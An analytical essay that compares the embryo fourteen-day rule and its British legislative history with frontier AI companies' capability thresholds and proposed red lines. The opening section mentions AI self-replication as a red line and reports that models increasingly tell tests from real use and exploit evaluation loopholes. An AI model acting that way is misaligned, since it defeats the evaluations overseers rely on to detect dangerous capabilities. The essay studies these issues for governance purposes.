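# Bright-line limits and capability thresholds: what the embryo fourteen-day rule shows about governing advancing AI

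## Two ways to limit an advancing technology

Under the fourteen-day rule, researchers may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The rule is law in some countries and a guideline in others. Its best-known statement came in 1984 from a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, who wanted a limit that people could count in days.

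The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have limited themselves differently. Since 2023, many have published frontier safety policies. These policies describe abilities a model might acquire, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model has those abilities.

An inspector can check the embryo rule by counting the days since fertilisation. An AI company's limit is harder to check because somebody has to design tests, run them on the model and judge what the results mean, and the company whose product is at stake usually does much of this itself.

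The fourteen-day rule is a bright-line limit, meaning that anyone can tell from a simple observable fact whether a laboratory has crossed it. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, calls the rule a notable success in science policy and credits its clarity, stability and the public trust it has fostered.

The AI companies' limits are capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes these as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. It finds them in nine of the twelve company policies then in existence. As of late 2025, Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons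 of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools they had in 2021.

An evaluation is a test or study used to decide whether a model has reached such a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Someone then had to judge whether the results amounted to significant help. Unlike a count of days, such results can be inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons.

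Both kinds of limit depend on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for something that matters but that nobody can measure or agree on. People disagree about when an embryo begins to matter morally, and no measurement can settle the question, so the number of days serves as a proxy. The number has some basis in biology, because at about day fifteen the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks the start of the body plan and the end of the period in which twins can form. But an inspector can go by the date without examining the embryo under a microscope. In AI, biology questions and supervised trials are substitutes for a real attempt to build a weapon, which would be unethical to run.

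In the embryo rule, the proxy is part of the limit, so people argue about whether fourteen is the right number and hardly ever about whether a given embryo has reached it. A capability threshold specifies the feared ability directly. Few people dispute that the ability is worth fearing, so they argue instead about whether the model has it.

### Red lines that are not bright lines

Campaigners and scientists have asked for firmer limits, usually called red lines, than company thresholds. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This definition covers how serious a prohibition is, but not how easily anyone could tell that a developer had broken it. For many of the proposed lines, it would be hard to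 tell.

The red line on self-replication, which appears on nearly every list, is in practice a capability threshold with a ban attached instead of a list of safeguards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, holds that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans expressly approve and assist. This prohibits the ability as well as the act, and a model that has never copied itself may still be able to. To find out, testers have to put the model in a controlled setting, give it tools and see how far it gets. They must decide how much help to allow, and what to conclude if it completes most of the steps but fails at one. The ability also has several parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes it as replicating across servers, managing one's own deployment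 and earning the revenue to keep going, and a model might manage one of these without the others. The IDAIS statement itself calls for "red line testing regimes" and puts the burden on developers to demonstrate, by evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines.

A bright line might still work if it forbids an act instead of an ability. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, proposes that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. An act is easier to observe than an ability, provided someone is monitoring the server where it happens. But deciding whether a model copied itself "autonomously" still takes judgement when an engineer has told it to start whatever processes it needs, and the breach may be discovered only after the copy is out of reach.

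Russell and his co-authors want a red line to be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere, but they concede that several of their nine examples fall short. For example, what counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking.

None of this rules out bright lines in AI. Another of their examples, a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are not human, comes close to being one because any user can check for the disclosure. A compute threshold, a legal trigger set at a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, also comes close. But the dangers people fear most come from what a model can do, and tests of that have become less reliable. Inspecting an embryo does not change how it develops, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and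 exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of fifty miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice economically, based on when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this beforehand for a rule, so a rule takes more work to write. A standard takes less work to write but more to apply, because each driver has to guess what is reasonable and each court has to decide afterwards.

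Suppose that fixing the right speed in advance takes a lawmaker 1,000 units of effort, and that working it out afresh takes 10 units on each occasion. A rule then takes less total effort than a standard once there are more than a hundred occasions. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and much alike, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. Embryo cultures are alike in the respect that matters, their age. The most advanced AI models arrive a few at a time, each different from the last, and knowledge of what makes them dangerous is still changing. Microsoft gives roughly this reason in its policy for preferring qualitative thresholds, which leave flexibility while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. So the companies' choice of something close to a standard is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

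Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires, which is harder under a standard. A standard also favors whoever knows most about the case. An AI company knows better than any outsider what its model can do and what a delay would cost, and it can use that knowledge to its advantage when it interprets a word like "meaningful".

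A weakness of rules is that they get some cases wrong. The fourteen-day rule stops a day-sixteen experiment that might explain why some pregnancies fail early, while the day limit alone would not stop a pointless experiment on day ten. A standard that forbade research on any embryo of moral significance would in principle catch exactly the right cases, but different ethics committees would apply it differently. Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from when its content is decided, which many discussions fail to do. A lawmaker who thinks a simple rule fits poorly can write a more complicated one, with exceptions for valuable experiments, and still settle everything in advance.

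Capability thresholds have features of both rules and standards, but they are mostly standards. Companies write them in advance, as lawmakers write rules, but words such as "significantly" get most of their meaning only when the evaluation results come in, and the company that wrote the words usually interprets those results. Two developers, xAI and Magic, rely more on numerical benchmark scores. This makes their policies more like rules, which also means they can fit the risk poorly. A model can exceed a set score and be harmless, or fall short of it because the testers did not draw out everything it could do.

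### Focal points

Once people start pushing on a limit, it matters a great deal whether the limit falls at a natural stopping point, which cost and fit don't capture. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in the context of the Cold War. In an exercise described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), he gave players a map showing two opposing forces and asked each player to draw the line his troops should occupy, without contacting the other side. If the two lines matched, both sides avoided a battle. Nearly two-thirds of the players drew the line exactly along the river on the map. The fifteen who avoided the river drew fourteen different lines.

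The river was the one boundary that each player could expect the other to think of, though it was not the fairest or the best for either side. Such a solution is usually called a focal point. Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can come down to 50 and stop there, because he can answer a demand for more with the question "If not here, where?" If he comes down to 49, he has no such answer, and the other side will assume that he will keep sliding, even though the two positions are worth almost the same.

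This is why a conspicuous line can be easier to defend than a better one. Schelling's historical example was poison gas, which the powers did not use in the Second World War. He granted that some other limits, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only for defending forces, might have made sense, and that many would have been more even-handed. But each would have raised questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, which "no gas" avoided. Similarly, embryologists might make a respectable scientific case for stopping at day seventeen or day twenty, but anyone who accepted it would then have to explain why not a day later.

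The embryo rule doesn't fully fit Schelling's theory, because he thought durable limits had to differ in kind from their alternatives, and fourteen days is only a point on a scale. Still, two weeks is a round figure, the primitive streak appears at about that time, and one country after another has used the same number. Schelling allowed that precedent, or even an arbitrary mark, could serve as a limit when nothing better was available. The thirty-eighth parallel, a line of latitude that follows no river, was a strong focus for the stalemate in Korea. But a limit that rests on shared expectation is vulnerable to a first breach. Schelling expected the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war, however small the bomb, to ruin the distinction between nuclear and other weapons for later wars. If he was right, a first extension of the embryo limit would add days and also weaken the limit itself,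 because the new number would lack the history of the old one.

Exceptions can also make a limit less obvious. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without conferring. Most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most fell back on an even split. The extra facts were relevant, but they obscured the proportional answer. A lawmaker who follows Kaplow and writes a more complicated rule gets a better fit, but may well lose the obvious line that people can settle on without conferring.

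Capability thresholds do badly by this measure. The help that a model gives a would-be weapon maker increases by degrees, and the word "meaningful" doesn't mark a particular point in that increase, so a company can move its threshold a little further out without passing an obvious marker. The companies also haven't settled on a common wording. In late 2025, Anthropic's threshold referred to people with a basic technical background, OpenAI's to novices, with the model's help measured against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's to additional harm by "low to medium resourced actors".

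It is unclear how far the theory applies. Schelling's experiments were informal and used a few dozen people at most. More importantly, his players all preferred some agreement to none. A focal point helps people hold a limit they already want, but a company that would rather have no limit has no reason to look for a focal point.

### Four questions about durability

Commercial pressure on a limit comes from people who would earn more, or lose less to a rival, if the limit were looser. The claim that a limit has withstood this pressure can mean four things, and a limit may do well on one and badly on another.

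Compliance with the embryo rule depends on whether any laboratory kept an embryo past day fourteen. Compliance with a capability threshold depends on whether the company ran the evaluations it had promised and had safeguards ready when the results required them. This is harder to check, because a company that never declares a threshold reached will never appear to have broken its commitments.

Judging whether a limit has held includes checking whether its text has changed. Changing a statute requires a vote of the legislature, but a company can simply publish a new version of its policy. It can therefore rewrite a limit shortly before it would apply and never technically break it. Revisions don't necessarily weaken a policy, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison include provisions for updates, which is reasonable given how fast AI is changing. The important questions are whether a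 revision loosens or tightens the limit, and whether it came just as the limit was about to restrict the company.

A rule's wording can stay the same while the work it was meant to govern moves outside its scope. Embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to resemble embryos, do not come from fertilisation, so there is no day from which to start counting. Compute thresholds can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

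Compliance is evidence of a limit's strength only when someone gives something up to comply. Nobody gives anything up by obeying a ban on what cannot yet be done, or by keeping a promise to pause that no test result has ever triggered. Compliance starts to be informative when a scientist ends a culture that would have kept growing, or a company holds back a model that its customers would have paid for. The stability that the *Hastings Center Report* commentary admires in the fourteen-day rule is therefore evidence of resistance to pressure only for the years in which somebody could have gone past day fourteen and wanted to.

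## 1978 to 1990: how the fourteen-day limit was chosen and made law

In July 1978, in Oldham in the north of England, Lesley Brown gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, mix them with sperm in a dish and transfer a resulting embryo to her womb. The technique also gave scientists living human embryos to study in the laboratory, and no British law regulated that research.

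An American body was the first to propose the fourteen-day limit, although the limit is usually associated with Britain. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could not fund IVF research until an ethics board had advised on whether it was acceptable. Vanderbilt University applied for such funding in 1977, and after the first IVF birth, in England in 1978, the department asked the board to consider the whole subject. The board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other documents. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) found the research acceptable on several conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond the stage "normally associated with the completion of implantation (14 days after fertilization)". In implantation, the embryo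 embeds itself in the lining of the womb. The board gave no further argument for the number when it discussed its conclusions.

The report had little legal effect, partly because the board made only modest claims in it. By "acceptable" the members meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted", and they declined to advise on whether the government should pay for the research. Congress never made the condition law. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later described a policy that in effect barred federal money for research on human embryos. There was therefore no publicly funded research for the condition to govern, and private laboratories were free to ignore it.

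### The Warnock Committee

The British government announced its own committee in July 1982, chaired by Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included seven doctors and scientists, none of them directly involved in IVF, as well as solicitors, social workers and a theologian (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019, *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*). The senior scientist was Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist who ran a Medical Research Council unit. The committee devoted its second meeting to a seminar in which she taught the other members embryology.

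Much of the evidence submitted to the Warnock committee opposed embryo research. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) examined 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations and found 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 unclear. The letters were more one-sided, and a committee that followed them would have recommended a ban. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019), which used government files released in 2016 to reconstruct the committee's work, reports that by November 1983 officials had counted 284 letters against experiments on embryos and another 123 against IVF or surrogacy, compared with eight in support of IVF.

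### The first four weeks of development

Understanding the committee's choice requires some embryology. After fertilisation the egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight, and within a few days it has become a ball of cells, which then hollows out. Most of these cells will form the placenta and the membranes around the foetus, and only a small cluster on the inside will contribute to the body. The embryo begins to implant around day five or six, and implantation takes about a week.

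Meanwhile the inner cluster flattens into a disc. The primitive streak appears as a line at one end of the disc at about day fifteen, although the committee's minutes record it as just beginning to form at day fourteen. Cells migrate through the streak and spread out underneath, forming three layers from which all the tissues of the body develop. The streak also fixes which end will be the head. Until the streak appears, the embryo can split into identical twins. A disc may also develop two streaks, or it may develop none, and without a streak no foetus forms.

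The first neural tissue appears a little later, at around day seventeen, when part of the upper layer starts to thicken into a plate. The plate then folds into a tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The tube normally closes by about day twenty-eight, several days after the heart starts beating.

The organisations that gave evidence picked different points in this sequence, and so arrived at different days.

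| Approximate day | What happens in the embryo | Who wanted the limit about there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | Implantation begins | University of Glasgow's medical faculty |
| 11 to 14 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council; Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 to 15 | Twinning ends and the primitive streak appears | British Medical Association |
| 17 | Neural tissue begins to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
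| 21 | The neural plate is folding into a tube | Lothian Health Board; Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh |

Even a single marker could be dated to different days. The committee's briefing paper put the end of implantation at day eleven or twelve, while the American board had put it at day fourteen.

### November and December 1983

The committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo experiments. Its officials had prepared a paper with three possible cut-off points: the beginning of implantation, the end of implantation, and fourteen days. They warned that people who proposed cut-offs tended to base them on how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, and that a technological breakthrough could overturn such a limit. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, made the same point when Franklin and a colleague interviewed her in 2008. If the committee had relied on what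 was technically possible and "some clever person" had then kept embryos going for twenty-one days, it would have had no defence left. The concern was justified, since researchers grew embryos to day thirteen in 2016. The committee therefore needed to base its limit on something about the embryo itself.

McLaren wrote a discussion paper called "Where to Draw the Line?", which described several landmarks that people had suggested as limits. Nobody has found the paper, though McLaren published an article under the same title in 1984. Franklin thinks it very likely that the discussion paper was the basis of the committee's whole strategy.

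Franklin dates the key decision to the November meeting, but the documents she quotes indicate that members chose the number a month later. Two days after the meeting, Croft wrote to the Home Office that members had not yet chosen a cut-off, though she expected one much earlier than the twenty days its chief inspector had suggested. The December minutes record the decision. Some members proposed fourteen days because they believed that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. According to the minutes, implantation would also be complete by then and the streak just starting. Members therefore seem to have chosen fourteen partly because other people already had, much as Schelling's theory of focal points predicts.

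At first the committee wanted to put nearly all of this into the limit itself. The December wording was "Not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", and it also referred to the primitive streak. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended a limit that was simply the end of the fourteenth day after fertilisation.

### A number that people could count

The committee had agreed early on that when life begins was a matter of belief as much as of science. Its members explained in the report that they had instead gone directly to the question of "how it is right to treat the human embryo". They also had practical reasons for doing so. Hammond-Browning argues that, with such divided evidence, the committee could never have agreed on the embryo's moral status, and that finding it had full status from fertilisation would have threatened the Abortion Act of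 1967.

All sixteen members accepted that the law should give the embryo some protection. The majority added that the respect it was owed was not absolute, and that researchers could weigh it against the benefits of their work. This view partly answers the question the committee had set aside. If researchers may destroy an embryo on day ten but not on day twenty, its claim to protection presumably grows as it develops. Hammond-Browning calls this a gradualist position and found only one submission that stated it clearly. In that submission, the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis suggested that an embryo's value rises "from zero to 'infinity'" between conception and birth.

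Someone who thinks an embryo's moral status rises gradually still has to choose a point where research should stop. McLaren's embryology made a point near two weeks plausible. She argued that before the primitive streak forms, the embryo has no neural tissue and so cannot feel pain, and that it could still become two people. She said that if she had to point to a stage and say "This is where I began being me", it would be when the streak forms.

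Warnock wanted the limit set in days rather than by the streak itself. In a 2008 interview she said a developmental point was "no good" because people could dispute it. Another scientist might find a different point that seemed more important, or a researcher might claim that a particular embryo was developing late. The committee needed a limit that let people "count the days on the calendar" and then say that the embryo had to be destroyed.

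The fourteen-day limit is therefore a proxy for the primitive streak, which is itself a proxy for a moral status on which people could not agree. Counting days instead of checking for the streak does little harm, because embryos develop it at about the same age, and at worst a researcher has to stop growing a slow embryo a day early. The streak is a much more questionable proxy for moral status.

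In October 1983 Croft noted that Warnock saw no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off. She could therefore defend the fourteen-day limit without believing that day fourteen was morally special. Others accepted the limit for different reasons. Some thought individuality began at the primitive streak, some were thinking of pain, and some wanted research to continue and could see that the public would not tolerate it without a limit.

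Moral uncertainty and the need for a law that Parliament might pass together led to a limit near fourteen days. Warnock wrote openly in 1985 that there was no point in recommending legislation that could never get through. Moral uncertainty doesn't lead to that figure by itself. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that an embryo is a person from fertilisation has a strong reason to forbid destructive research on day one, while someone who is confident that nothing matters until the embryo can feel could allow research for much longer.

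### The charge of arbitrariness, and the dissents

Immanuel Jakobovits, the Chief Rabbi, described the limit as a compromise "splitting the difference at some random point". Warnock conceded in 2017 that the criticism was partly justified. She wrote that the committee had not picked the number at random, but that it "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different".

This is a good answer to a complaint about the exact number. For any limit on a continuous process, such as a voting age of eighteen, a slightly different limit would have worked nearly as well. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) insists that fourteen days was not arbitrary, because the committees gave specific reasons for it, such as the appearance of the primitive streak. The committees did give those reasons, but they would have supported day thirteen or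 day sixteen almost as well.

The argument from twinning does not adequately explain why the line should fall in the first weeks at all. The philosopher John Harris objected in 1985 that if an embryo matters because of its potential, that potential is present before the primitive streak appears as much as after. The streak, he argued, "just makes clear how many potential human beings are present". This seems to me a serious problem for the argument, since not knowing whether an embryo will become one person or two is no evidence that it is not yet anyone. Critics on the other side, including the British Humanist Society and the Association for Spina Bifida and Hydrocephalus, suggested a more flexible limit or none. Croft, who thought the argument about individuality had persuaded most of the committee, later called the justification for fourteen days "tortuous".

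Seven of the sixteen members dissented in writing on embryo research. Three of them, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, opposed all experiments on human embryos. They thought it wrong to create something that could become a person "and then deliberately to destroy it". The other four, Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross, accepted research on embryos left over from IVF treatment but opposed creating embryos for research.

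Thirteen members accepted some embryo research, and nine supported all of the committee's recommendations on it. The dissents were about whether scientists should experiment on embryos at all and where the embryos should come from, and a time limit could not resolve either disagreement. Warnock thought the split helped the report, because a united committee would have been unrepresentative of the public. The anti-abortion group LIFE called the dissenters' objections "woefully weak-kneed".

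### From Powell's bill to the free votes

Parliament's first response was to try to ban the research. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who was by then an Ulster Unionist, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have made embryo research a crime. On 15 February 1985, the House of Commons approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66, with support from several parties (Hansard, 1985). The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) said the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on the Warnock compromise.

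The fourteen-day limit survived in 1985 because Powell's bill ran out of parliamentary time, not because the limit was clear. It was a private member's bill, so it depended on a few Friday sittings unless the government gave it more, and most of the Cabinet had abstained, according to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985). On Friday 7 June Andrew Bowden, a Conservative MP, tried to win the bill an extended sitting. Before he could speak, members debated the calling of a by-election in Wales, a debate that runs to more than 25,000 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985). Bowden rose at 2.15 in the afternoon, with the sitting nearly over, and the bill never became law. Ken Hargreaves, who brought forward a similar bill the next year, complained to the House that a minority's tactics had defeated a huge majority.

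The delay gave scientists a chance to show that they could keep to the limit without a law. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the Warnock recommendations, including the fourteen-day limit. Scientists complied, and several scholars cited by Matthews and Gallego Marquez think that this helped bring about the eventual law. The fourteen-day limit was easy to keep, however. Matthews and colleagues point out that nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. Opponents of research who accepted the compromise therefore gave up their demand for a ban in exchange for a limit that ruled out only experiments nobody could yet do.

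The two sides also fought over the term "pre-embryo", which supporters of the limit began to use for the embryo before the streak. Matthews and Gallego Marquez trace the term to McLaren. The committee had agreed at its first meeting to use "embryo" for the whole of the first eight weeks, but a briefing paper from the autumn of 1983 already referred to a "pre-embryonic period" that came before "the embryo proper". The biology was sound, since most of the early cells go to the placenta and membranes. Still, an experiment on a pre-embryo sounds less troubling than the same experiment on an embryo, and critics attacked the distinction as spurious. Spain adopted the term in its policy, but scientists generally did not.

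The government introduced its own bill at the end of the decade and let members of both Houses vote on research according to conscience. The bill contained two alternative clauses, one allowing research and the other prohibiting it. The House of Lords voted first and chose to allow research. On 23 April 1990 the Commons debated an amendment that would have reversed that choice. Campaigners had sent every MP a plastic model of a foetus, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990), although an embryo at day fourteen is a flat disc of cells without limbs or a face.

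Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, opened the debate by setting out the arguments on each side and said he would vote to allow research. He listed the benefits scientists expected, including better infertility treatment and ways to detect genetic disease before an embryo was placed in the womb. He called the streak stage "a logical point" at which to stop. David Alton, an opponent of research, asked whether he believed personhood began after two weeks. According to Hansard, Clarke replied that he certainly did not. He thought a human being emerged gradually and that the law had to stop research somewhere.

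The Commons rejected the ban by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, published by The Christian Institute, a campaign group. These figures probably include the two tellers on each side, who count the votes, so the official result would be 364 to 193. Hammond-Browning attributes the reversal since 1985 to scientists presenting a united front and religious opponents becoming more divided. She also cites the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who found that genetic disease was a minor theme in the early debates but often the central one later.

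Turnout probably explains much of the change too. The vote for a ban fell by only about forty between 1985 and 1990, while the vote for research rose by about 300. Some of the new supporters had entered Parliament in the meantime, and others may have changed their minds. But many MPs had stayed away from Powell's Friday debate, so the 238 to 66 result had made Parliament look more hostile to research than it was.

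### The 1990 Act and its regulator

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* received royal assent on 1 November. Under section 3, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". Under the next subsection, the streak is taken to have appeared "not later than the end of the period of 14 days". That period begins with the day the egg and sperm are mixed and excludes any time the embryo is in storage.

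The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, describes this as a more precise definition of a potentially ambiguous biological term. It also addresses Warnock's worry about embryos that develop late. If an embryo has no streak by the end of the fourteenth day, the law treats the streak as present. In an earlier essay, which Hammond-Browning quotes, Franklin called the appearance of the streak "legally irrelevant". This is nearly right, but because the law says "not later than", a streak that appears earlier, say on day thirteen, ends the permitted period that day.

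The Act does not use the word "pre-embryo". It defines an embryo as beginning at the two-cell stage and applies the same rules to an egg in the process of fertilisation. Parliament adopted the fourteen-day limit without having to agree that anything before day fourteen was less than an embryo.

Anyone who keeps an embryo past the limit faces up to ten years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Keeping or using one without a licence within the fourteen days carries at most two years. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* leaves room for judgement about which research to allow within the limit, since a project must be necessary or desirable for one of a list of purposes, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. That test is closer to what Kaplow called a standard than to a rule like the fourteen-day limit.

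To apply both, Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes as the first body of its kind. A limit in days is easy to check only if somebody has recorded the starting day, so every licence holder must keep records in the form the HFEA specifies and let its staff inspect them at any reasonable time. The HFEA inspects licensed premises once a year unless its licence committee thinks a visit unnecessary, and a magistrate can authorise a search by force if there are grounds to suspect an offence. Parliament also limited the influence of the people the HFEA would regulate. Doctors, embryo researchers and funders of such research cannot be chair or deputy chair, and they must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members.

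## 1990 to 2015: why the embryo limit held

For twenty-five years after the 1990 Act, the British limit stayed at fourteen days and no laboratory reported growing a human embryo for longer. There are four common explanations. The limit was easy to check. A licensing regulator and the criminal law enforced it. It gave scientists secure permission to work up to day fourteen, so they had a reason to defend it. And no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for close to fourteen days, so the limit did not prevent any research that was feasible at the time.

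The technical explanation rests on the undisputed fact that scientists before 2016 could not keep embryos alive in culture for fourteen days. In a background paper for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), Charlotte Elves and Sheelagh McGuinness put the practical maximum at seven to nine days. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research* puts it at about seven. Elves and McGuinness write that the limit "did not in reality circumscribe any activities" when Parliament introduced it. Scientists therefore had at least five days of legal room that they could not use. Anyone who credits the law with their restraint has to show that it had an effect beyond that of the difficulty of growing embryos.

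### How the limit spread

Other countries dealt with embryo research very differently, so we can compare the explanations. In 2019, Matthews and Gallego Marquez published a survey of the rules in 21 countries that spend heavily on research.

| Policy | Number of countries | Countries, with the year of the law or guideline for most |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of fourteen days or the primitive streak | 9 | United Kingdom (1990), Australia (2002), Netherlands (2002), Canada (2004), Sweden (2006), Spain (2007), Taiwan (2007), South Korea (2008), Japan (2010) |
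| Fourteen days as guidance only | 5 | China (2003), France, India, Israel, United States |
| Ban on embryo research | 5 | Germany (1990), Austria (1992), Italy (2004), Turkey (2005), Russia (2016) |
| Limit of seven days | 1 | Switzerland (2003) |
| No time limit | 1 | Brazil |

The agreement was a little weaker than these counts suggest. France and Israel appear in the guidance group, but the survey found no time limit in French law or in Israel's guidelines. Scientists in such countries seem to follow international guidelines instead. Japan's limit is in ministry guidelines, not a statute. The rules in South Korea and Taiwan mention only the primitive streak, not a number of days, so an inspector there would have to examine the embryo, which Warnock had wanted to avoid.

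Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, finds a version of the fourteen-day limit in almost every country that specifically permits embryo research. Governments writing laws in the 2000s could have chosen day twelve or day twenty without affecting any experiment, but most of those that allowed the research chose fourteen. The number served as a focal point, which it could do whether or not the limit stopped anyone.

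The United States had no federal law limiting how long a privately funded laboratory could keep an embryo, so it relied on professional norms. In *Moving the Line?*, Matthews, Iltis and colleagues trace the voluntary limit through guidelines from the country's main society for reproductive medicine in 1986 and the National Academies in 2010. The International Society for Stem Cell Research included the limit in its 2016 guidelines. American scientists were reluctant to break it even though they faced no legal penalty.

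A British scientist who kept an embryo for fifteen days risked up to ten years in prison, an American risked colleagues' disapproval, and a Brazilian would have broken no time limit. Yet no embryo passed day fourteen in any of the three countries. If the threat of prison had been holding scientists back, some embryos should have passed that point in places without the threat. Their absence is what one would expect if nobody knew how to grow embryos for that long. Criminal law therefore can't explain why scientists complied in these years, though it may help explain why the public tolerated their work.

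Countries with stricter laws are a better test of whether a limit can last when it blocks research that scientists could otherwise do. Germany's and Austria's bans ruled out experiments that scientists elsewhere were already doing, and both were still in force when the survey appeared. Switzerland's seven-day limit was also close to what laboratories could manage, although Swiss law allowed scientists to use embryos only for deriving stem cells, which takes five or six days. So an embryo law could last without being a compromise between supporters and opponents of research. Scientists did find ways around the bans. *Embryoid research calls for reassessment of legal regulations* explains that Austrian law permits research on embryonic stem cells derived abroad, and that several Austrian groups use them.

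### Permission as well as prohibition

Scientists might have valued the fourteen-day rule for the research it allowed, even if it stopped no experiments. The lawyer Margaret Brazier, whom Elves and McGuinness quote, wrote that "regulation was the price for ensuring the 'legitimacy' of such research". Franklin describes a similar bargain in which scientists could continue this work if they accepted close surveillance backed by criminal penalties. She also thinks British law was resilient because it did not depend on one absolute ethical principle, so Parliament could revise it without giving up its foundation.

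Jonathan Montgomery, who chaired the Nuffield Council at the time, explains the bargain as a division of decisions between the law and the HFEA. After day fourteen, the law treats the ethical question as closed, and no scientific benefit can justify an experiment. Before then, the HFEA weighs each project. The HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) sets out two tests: the project must need human embryos, and it must serve a purpose on the legal list. A scientist whose project passed both could start work without reopening the national argument about the embryo's moral status.

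The British government also saw the law as an advantage. In the foreword to its draft *Human Tissue and Embryos Bill*, which preceded the 2008 Act, it listed the HFEA and the 2001 law on stem-cell research among the reasons people regarded Britain as a leader in reproductive technology. Chan argues more broadly that having some limit mattered more than its exact position. In her view, the regulation succeeded because the limit came out of moral deliberation, had political legitimacy, and was backed by a regulator and serious penalties.

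This explains why scientists and ministers would defend the whole arrangement, but not why the limit was fourteen days. A limit of twelve or twenty days would have given scientists the same security if Parliament and the public had accepted it.

It is harder to establish whether the public trusted embryo research because of the limit. Participants at the Nuffield Council's workshop in December 2016 discussed whether the rule had reconciled opposing values or had been a "ceasefire". One thought that some groups had accepted it with "quiet resignation", while the majority were happy to defer to it. Another said it had been designed to win over "swing voters" who would not otherwise have supported the research. These are the impressions of people who knew the system well. Elves and McGuinness decline to guess at public attitudes, which they say would take careful empirical work to establish.

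Philosophical arguments about trust don't fill this gap. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, sets out an argument that because research improves lives and needs public trust to continue, there is good reason to preserve that trust. She takes this as a reason to seek a compromise that accommodates competing views of the embryo. If she is right, governments should look for limits the public can trust, but her argument doesn't show that the public trusted the fourteen-day limit, or that it would have trusted research less if the limit had been a different number of days.

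### The changes of 2001 and 2008

Parliament twice loosened the law on embryo research without changing the fourteen-day limit. The first change concerned embryonic stem cells, which are taken from an embryo five or six days old and can grow into many kinds of tissue. The research purposes Parliament approved in 1990 centred on reproduction, and scientists now wanted to study other diseases.

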